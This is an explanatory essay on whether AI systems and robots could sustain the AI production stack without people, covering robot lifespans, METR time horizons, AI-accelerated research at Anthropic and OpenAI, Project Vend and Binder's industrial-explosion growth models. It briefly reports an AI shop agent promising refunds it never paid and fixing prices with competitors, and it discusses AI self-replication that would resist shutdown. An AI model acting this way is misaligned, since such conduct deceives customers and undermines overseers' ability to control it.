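Most factory work does not need a humanoid robot. Lee pointed out that if a person puts a box of parts beside it, a simpler robot can usually do 90% of a task more cheaply, and it is easier to repair. He therefore expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines, such as arms bolted to the floor and self-driving trucks, and to hire people to carry parts, unload the trucks and repair the robots.

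On this view, automation does not necessarily reduce the total number of workers. If factories need one-hundredth as many people for each product, but the industry makes a hundred times as many products, the industry will employ as many people as before. Lee therefore pays special attention to humanoids. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra doubts that humanoids are quite so important, and thinks specialised robots could account for much of the reduction in the number of people AI needs.

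Binder draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. By then somebody would probably have automated the remaining task. This is a good reply to the claim that a few stubborn jobs would prevent rapid growth. But it does not help with Cotra's test, because if everyone died there would be no freed workers, and the missing 5% could stop everything else.

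Humanoids also matter more in Cotra's test than in an ordinary business plan. If people disappeared suddenly, robots would have to use ladders, valves and switchboards designed for human hands before they could replace them. Lee suggested that robots with poor hands could still be very useful if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. That would work well if people had enough time to do it.

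### How often robots need replacing

Robots wear out, so an AI population would need to keep building new ones even if it never grew. If it has *N* robots and each lasts *L* years, it must build *N*/*L* a year. Lee had in mind 100 million to a billion robots to replace human labour. Maintaining 100 million would take 100 million new robots a year if each lasted one year, or 10 million if each lasted ten. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so with one-year robots the AI population would need something the size of the global car industry just to keep the number of robots constant. The higher forecast for 2026 is an output of 60,000 robots a year, which could maintain a stock of only 600,000 even if every robot lasted ten years.

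The robots would also have to build their own replacements. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot works 6,000 hours a year and that replacing it takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the work in mines and parts factories. A robot that lasted two months would do only enough work to replace itself, while one that lasted five years would do 30 times as much.

| Working life | New robots needed each year | Share of all robot labour spent on replacements |
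|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 billion | 200% |
| 1 year | 100 million | 17% |
| 3 years | 33 million | 6% |
| 10 years | 10 million | 1.7% |

A robot that lasts a month does 500 hours of work but takes 1,000 hours of work to replace, so a population of such robots would shrink however clever the AI was. Robots that last a year could sustain their numbers, though about a sixth of them would be needed to build replacements. Extending their lifespan beyond about three years would save relatively little additional labour.

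Repairs can make a robot last much longer. Lee's example was an elbow motor that wears out after a week, sending the whole robot back to the factory. If another robot could fit a new motor on the spot, the population would need many more spare motors but far fewer replacement robots. Repairs also take labour. If robots ran for 100 hours between failures, and each repair took another robot five hours, a working fleet of 100 million would need about 5 million robot mechanics.

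Batteries could make a bigger difference than that. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for two hours is available only half the time, so keeping 100 million robots at work would take 200 million. Swapping batteries would avoid most of this loss, but the AI population would have to make extra batteries.

### Robots that build and repair robots

Robots already help to build robots. The best-known example is a factory near Mount Fuji owned by FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots. According to widely repeated accounts, it has made robots with robots since 2001 and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. It is still far from running indefinitely, because it buys chips, bearings and electricity from industries that employ people, and people fix the faults that build up during an unsupervised run. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a development programme for self-replicating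 machines that only begins with assembling robots from finished parts.

Repair seems to be further behind. Ai and colleagues end their paper on π0.7 by thanking their technicians for "robot maintenance and repair". No company appears to have shown robots finding and fixing each other's faults in everyday use without human help. Changing a battery is a start, but designers expect users to remove battery packs. To repair a worn forearm, a robot may have to open a casing, unplug small connectors and feel whether a new part has seated properly. Brooks thinks these kinds of movement need touch.

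Even so, robots might learn to repair other robots before they can repair a power station. A manufacturer can make thousands of identical robots, make the parts that fail most often easy to reach, and bring every broken robot to the same bench, but it can't do the same for a transformer on a hillside.

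## Can AI systems do the planning, engineering and research?

If everyone died, AI systems would have to decide which equipment robots should repair first, order parts, find out why a batch of chips had failed, and design substitutes for materials that ran out. Some of these jobs would take a skilled person months. Most tests of AI use shorter, more clearly defined tasks, especially programming, because a computer can check the answers.

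### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

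$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{k}.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person takes, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

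| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
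| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a calculation error, lowering the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The very wide interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The longest values are unreliable because METR has nearly run out of tasks that the best models fail. Its January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. One badly written task can therefore move an estimate by hours. METR warns that any measurement on this set above 16 hours is unreliable.

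METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 a year. The annual growth factor therefore varies nearly fivefold depending on the starting date, and the trend may not continue. The estimates also depend on the tasks used. On METR's previous set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89.

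Part of the recent speed may come from measuring progress by task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so the 89-day figure includes some growth within this easier range. The growth since early 2025 was outside it, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

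### Success half the time

The horizon at higher success rates matters more for self-sufficiency, because a power station that ran correctly half the time would be useless, and that horizon is much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%.

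Those two values give a *k* of about 0.58. If the same curve held at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, so this figure is more a reason to be cautious about the curve at the extremes than an estimate of what Opus 4.5 can do. Measuring a 99% horizon would take a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

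Failures add up over a long project, as they do over the steps of a robot's job. Suppose a project has twenty tasks, the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, and any uncorrected failure ruins the project. The chance of finishing is

$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.01.$$

Now suppose that the agent notices every failure and may try each task up to three times. It fails a task only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.8% of the time, and the chance of finishing is

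$$(1-0.2^3)^{20}\approx 0.85.$$

| Success per attempt | Failures noticed | Chance of finishing all twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 1% |
| 80% | half | 9% |
| 80% | nine in ten | 54% |
| 80% | all | 85% |
| 90% | none | 12% |
| 99% | none | 82% |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and catches every mistake does slightly better than one that succeeds 99% of the time and never checks, so noticing errors matters as much as skill. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that newer models had longer horizons mainly because they were more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes.

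The calculation is optimistic in assuming that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR found that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails. Retries are also much slower in a chip factory than in software.

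### Research inside the AI companies

Cotra expects a self-sufficient AI population to need new science. The best evidence on whether AI systems can do research comes from AI development, because the companies that sell AI agents also use them and have begun to publish the results.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, though they describe its own work. *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, counts a success when an agent completes a research task on its own, and measures the task's length by estimating how long a person would have needed. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at launching them (35%) or writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%). OpenAI concludes that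 people are still central to the work. Its researchers do value the help, since the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices.

The writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the same data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's tests would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

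Some of that gap arises because METR's professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. After allowing for this, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too high, probably because real work is messier than a test. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had expected, but success on the longest tasks nearly tripled between March and October. The agents seem to be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones.

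Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude took the lead while people supervised. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Neither figure measures how much research could continue without people. A company could use AI to write all its code and still need its staff to decide which experiments to run.

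Independent researchers have found the same weakness in judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but the engineering was not what went wrong.

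METR has since added work of this kind to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. However, when models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

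This pattern exists because developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can mark millions of attempts. They can't do the same for choices of research direction, since it may take years to find out which were good. Much of the work in the AI production stack lies between these extremes. A control program can measure the voltage on a grid at any moment, but it takes a decade to find out whether opening a new copper mine was the right decision.

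### Does faster AI research feed on itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further, a process called recursive self-improvement. Progress keeps accelerating only if the speed of research grows faster than the amount of research each new generation of AI needs. Suppose each generation makes research 30% faster. If the next one takes 20% more work than the last, it will arrive in 92% of the time (1.2/1.3), and progress accelerates. If it takes 50% more work, it will need 115% of the time, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more than before.

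After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the main public evidence is an index Anthropic calculates from its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

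METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, and little from AI working alone.

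Anthropic promised extra security and monitoring by the time its AI made two years of progress possible in one, and said in August that it had not reached that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment from Cotra, who thinks Anthropic probably has reached it. This is her own reading of a report by her METR colleagues, and the confidence interval is consistent with either answer.

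Outsiders will find this hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from other AI developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's other reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had been just as doubtful in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk. It also complained that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of it.

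Naam offers two other explanations for the acceleration. One is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. The other is higher spending and other inputs, which seem to explain much of the change, according to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. Their finding does not necessarily contradict METR's. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, experiments or running its own AI agents.

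Another METR experiment, which compared what people and AI achieve for the same money, gives less reason to think AI could do research without people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models then each had up to $10,000 to improve a recent record. Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best agents were good value on a small budget, but people did better with a large one. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both older than the models behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

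These findings support a real speed-up with people still involved, but they don't yet show that it would continue without them. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Faster software research would also not by itself shorten the months it takes to make a wafer.

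### AI systems in business

Running a business is a better test of planning than a single task, because mistakes carry over from one day to the next. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran such a test in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

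In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking customers and costs. Loss-making weeks became rare. People still did the physical work and had to rescue the agents from awkward situations with customers. The agents were once ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their office to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

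Cotra wrote in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet manage a profitable vending machine. That is a little harsh, since the second phase had profitable weeks, though they depended on a lot of human help.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and has to order, stock and price goods. In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely. In bad runs, models forgot orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered, and one tried to report its daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In a second version that simulates a year, Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 and Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could make $63,000.

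A business can make more profit without being better managed. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds it never paid and agreed with competitors to fix prices. These tactics raise one shop's profits without producing more goods, so they would not help a population that had to make everything it used.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent a real shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease, and the agent hired people to work in it. Binder compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand, though he thinks the awkwardness should not distract us from the trend. A shop is also easy to run in one respect, because other people run its suppliers. If people were gone, the AI would have to run the suppliers too.

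### Learning on the job

Cotra says that AI agents still lack flexible long-term memory and the ability to learn on the job. She thinks this is why they do worse than people on long, open-ended projects, even though they beat experts at some one-off tasks. She doubts that better instructions or tools would be enough to fix this.

The difficulty arises because a language model's weights normally stay the same after training, and its context window, the text it can take into account while working, can hold only a limited amount at one time. For longer jobs, engineers let the agent write notes and search them later. This works well for facts such as a supplier's address, but less well for skills. The agent also has to know what will matter later, find the right note when it does, and act on it. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude announced that it would stop offering discounts but was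 offering them again within days.

Time horizons partly hide this weakness. METR advises readers to compare its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because people who already know a project are often much faster. New employees gain that knowledge as they work, but an agent that could not learn from its work would still be like a new employee after ten years in the same factory, and Lee's point about the tacit knowledge of chip engineers would fully apply to it.

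The experiments do not establish how serious the problem is. In Vending-Bench, the models' breakdowns did not usually begin when their context windows filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. Poor judgement about what had gone wrong may have mattered more. A more direct test would leave an agent in one job for a year and count how often it repeats a mistake.

AI systems have one great advantage in passing on experience. When an experienced engineer retires, a company has to train another from the beginning, but if developers retrain a model on the records of its work, every copy can have the lessons at once. This would help a great deal in the years before self-sufficiency, while people are still around to choose and correct the records. It is less certain whether models could go on learning indefinitely without fresh human data.

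### Copying software onto other computers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that AI models' success rate on its tests of component skills for self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It adds that these tests are simplified, and that current models would be unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

An AI that could copy itself onto other people's computers might be very hard to shut down, but it would not be self-sufficient. Copying creates no new chips, so even an AI that had spread to every suitable server would depend on the people who run the power grid and the chip factories, though they might not know they were supporting it. Better planning and research could help AI do without those people, but how fast that happened would depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

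## How fast could a fully automated economy grow?

American physical output currently takes a few decades to double. Damon Binder calculates that it could double in about a year if machines did all the work. The main limit on growth today is the workforce. Each new factory needs workers, so there is little point in building factories much faster than the number of workers grows. Binder also points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could also manufacture its workers could turn nearly all its output into more factories, and the resulting rapid growth would be an industrial explosion.

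### One industry that builds itself

Suppose an economy's only industry makes machinery, using machinery as both raw material and equipment. To produce one unit a year, it uses up *a* units as material and needs *k* units of installed equipment. A fraction *δ* of that equipment wears out each year.

If the industry has *K* units of equipment, it produces *K*/*k* a year. It uses up a share *a* of this and spends *δK* on replacements. If nobody consumes anything, the rest becomes new equipment, and the industry grows at the rate

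$$g=\frac{1-a}{k}-\delta.$$

With *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *δ* = 0.1, the growth rate *g* is 0.73 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/*g*, or about 11 months. If each unit of output needed twice as much equipment, doubling would take about 2.2 years. The time would more than double because the growth rate before wear would halve, while the deduction for wear would stay the same.

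This is the simplest case of the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine in the parts store, worked out how to calculate this rate for an economy with many industries.

### Hundreds of industries

Real industries buy from one another, and input-output tables record what they buy. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how much electricity, ore and machining goes into each dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

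With many industries, the letters in the formula become tables of numbers. Let *x* be a list of every industry's output, and let *A* contain the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output. *B* contains the equipment and buildings it needs, and *D* the replacements for what wears out. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

$$x=Ax+Dx+gBx,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (I-A-D)\,x=g\,Bx,$$

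where *I* is the identity matrix. The equation says that each product goes into other products, replacements or new equipment, with nothing left over. For a connected industrial economy, only one mixture of industries satisfies it with every output above zero. The *g* that goes with that mixture is the von Neumann growth rate.

One industry can hold back the growth of another. For example, suppose a factory contains $500,000 of machines, uses $500,000 of electricity a year and makes $1 million of machines a year. Power stations also consist of machines, and supplying the factory's electricity takes $1 million of them. If machines don't wear out, this economy makes $1 million of machines a year with a stock of $1.5 million, so it grows at a rate of 1/1.5 = 0.67 a year and doubles in about a year. If power stations needed twice as many machines, the rate would fall to 1/2.5 = 0.4 a year and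 doubling would take 1.7 years, even though the factory hadn't changed.

### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series, Binder did this calculation for the United States. He used the government's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and official figures on equipment, buildings and how fast they wear out. He added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants because private industry depends on them. He assumed that machines replace every worker and that each industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

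Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000, since it uses much the same materials as a car. Working nearly around the clock, the robot would do the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth roughly $260,000 a year, so the robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it lasted that long.

Every job also needs computing. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a quadrillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight GPUs could replace about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, but his own figures for wages and total cost give about 17 days, which is still very short.

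The computing estimate is the less certain of the two, because Carlsmith's plausible values span a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, a server would replace one person and need more than four years to pay for itself. Binder tests only a tenfold increase, though he notes that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling rapidly.

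The results depend on how many hours a week factories run. On 9 May 2026 Binder revised his robot and computing costs to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The table gives the revised doubling times.

| How hard factories work | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.90 years | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
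| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.81 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, without stopping | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 year |

Binder thinks a robot economy would operate between the last two rows. His own table shows that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate by about two-fifths, though the economy would still double every year or two. His August essay therefore goes too far in saying that even such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

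In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would change a great deal. But even if the shares are only roughly right, fairly expensive robots would not prevent rapid growth, because most of the effort would go into the buildings, metal and machine tools that factories already need.

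### Delays, ore, energy and consumption

Construction delays matter far more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. Suppose an economy would grow at rate *r* if new equipment started work immediately, but the equipment actually takes *L* years to start. By then the economy is *e*<sup>*gL*</sup> times as large, so each investment adds proportionally less. Ignoring wear, the growth rate satisfies

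$$g=r\,e^{-gL}.$$

A one-year delay slows an economy that would otherwise grow at 3% a year only to 2.9%, but it slows one that would otherwise grow at 80% a year to 49%.

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working day and night could build one in three to six months. He counts only half of the construction time as delay, because crews install the last materials just before a factory opens. If robots work around the clock, a three-month delay for buildings lowers his growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73 a year, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.49.

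Ores also get poorer as miners use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and the ore's copper content would fall to about 0.37%. At ten times today's stock, the copper content would approach 0.1%. Below that, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes, and aluminium and iron are both abundant. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

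Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Building a second copy of the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion, and an economy five times today's size would need more than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates how fast the economy would grow if electricity replaced fossil fuels. With robots working around the clock, and at the energy prices he expects in 2030, growth would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.45 using solar panels with four hours of batteries, or 0.50 using nuclear power. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of batteries would not last through a night.

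People would also want to consume some of the output. If they reinvested half of it, the economy would double every 20 months, according to Binder. He thinks competition between companies and countries would push reinvestment higher. Human consumption wouldn't slow growth in Cotra's test, because that economy has no people. AI systems might still use output for purposes other than growth, including fighting one another.

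Binder's summary adds these costs one at a time.

| Costs included | Doubling time, working as now | Working around the clock, with maintenance | Working every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Plus robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
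| Plus household consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The third row assumes that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70 a year for factories that work around the clock. His separate results for clean energy are lower, with full electrification reducing the rate to about 0.5 even before construction delays. A doubling time of one and a half to two years therefore seems a better central estimate for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels, unless its technology improves.

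### An economy without imports

Binder assumes a closed economy. He sets exports to zero and does not explicitly discuss imports. The American tables count everything an industry buys, whether domestic or imported, so his calculation in effect requires the economy to make everything it uses by American methods.

This suits an AI population, which would have nobody to trade with. But the calculation assumes that the economy can make everything it needs, so it cannot test whether that is true. The United States buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The tables count such machines as output of the industry that makes equipment for chip factories, and Binder's economy can expand that industry like any other. The tables also group millions of products into 398 categories, so if nobody knew how to make one essential valve without people, the tables would not show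 it.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming that labour is free. He discounted the results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with the data. Among the rest, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54. The American result is therefore not peculiar to American industry. However, these countries all rely on many of the same foreign suppliers, so the comparison is no better a test of closure than the American calculation.

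### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mixture of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. Binder modelled the shift to the right mixture separately, using 71 broad industries. The model keeps household consumption at or above its present level, continues existing trade, and assumes that all additional output comes from American factories.

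Machinery and metal production could double in months because they start small. Electricity generation would grow more slowly, since it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. Binder expects it to double about four years after full automation becomes possible, and again two years later. Even if people reinvested only 30% of output and new equipment took a year to start operating, the first doubling would take less than seven years.

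Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because people would still be using most of them and houses contain little that a factory needs.

On Binder's assumptions, the number of robots would rise from almost none to about 20 million in four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year, if factories worked around the clock. Each robot would do the work of about four people, so 20 million could replace about 80 million workers. That is comparable to Cotra's guess that AI currently needs tens of millions of people. There could therefore be enough robot labour to run the AI production stack within several years of full automation, though the robots would also have to be in the right places.

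Binder may underestimate how hard the start would be, because he assumes that investors immediately redirect money towards growth and that automated construction works well from the beginning. But companies will probably have built many robots and automated factories before AI can do every job, so the economy may start from a better position than today's.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

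In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin before robots can replace workers. In the first stage, AI directs human labour. In the second, fully autonomous factories make more robots and factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom.

Forethought argues that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. This is much more optimistic than Binder's transition model, in which even a fully automated economy needs about five to eight years to increase its electricity eightfold. Forethought's tenfold increase would therefore have to come mostly from better methods and new technology, because there would not be time to build ten times as many power stations and factories.

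Data on existing factories give some idea of how much output could rise with better methods. Binder reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile for productivity produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Management, research, information technology and workers' education explain only about a third of the variation. If AI closed a third of that gap for the average factory, output would rise by perhaps 17%. AI could also keep factories open longer, move office workers into physical jobs and invent better machines. But a tenfold increase would need very large gains from those sources, and AI would still not be self-sufficient because the workforce would be human.

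The two estimates are much closer for the second stage. Forethought thinks fully autonomous factories using current physical technology could replicate about once a year, which is almost exactly Binder's central result.

Technology in such an economy would soon change. Binder expects that companies could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months just by choosing existing methods that suit robots. These companies would not need offices, and they could build cheap equipment that lasted a few years rather than decades. They might also return to some methods from the 1940s. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery, which ties up more capital. With cheap robot labour, a factory that used more labour and less machinery could be the better choice.

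New designs might let solar power grow much faster. A solar farm cannot replicate faster than it produces the energy needed to manufacture it, which takes about a year with current panels. Binder designed a very light solar power system intended to last only one year, using a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make on a large scale. He thinks it could double in between ten days and a month, after accounting for power lines, construction delays and the factories that make the panels. He is less sure about the rest of the economy, because robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels.

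Forethought uses biology to consider how fast tiny machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria can double in about 20 minutes in a laboratory broth, but the broth supplies many of the chemicals they would otherwise have to make. The fastest cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and simple nutrients, double in a couple of hours in good conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, takes a day or two. So physical systems can copy themselves much faster than once a year. But Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity or hold up large structures, and a machine that could do both might well copy itself more slowly.

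On Earth, none of these rates could last for long. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the land would produce roughly 6,000 terawatts. Power use would reach that level after about eight doublings. That many panels would also need more than five times today's copper reserves, close to all the copper geologists think the world's deposits contain, including undiscovered ones. At one doubling a year, growth would end within a decade unless the machines could use the oceans, another energy source or space.

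### What the estimates have in common

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek had reached similar results in 2023 for an economy with full automation. Simple economic models show why this is not surprising. If machines can do all the work, output depends only on the stock of capital. When the economy reinvests a share *s* of what is left after materials, the one-industry formula becomes

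$$g=\frac{s(1-a)}{k}-\delta.$$

In the earlier example, reinvesting half the surplus gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, the same as if the economy needed twice as much equipment. Growth can continue without new ideas because the economy can always build more workers, but in an ordinary growth model there are eventually too few people to operate extra machines.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in 2023. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they define it as growth of 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. They thought such growth plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence. The Foundation's review describes their work and an earlier report by Davidson as useful thought experiments, but limited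 in method.

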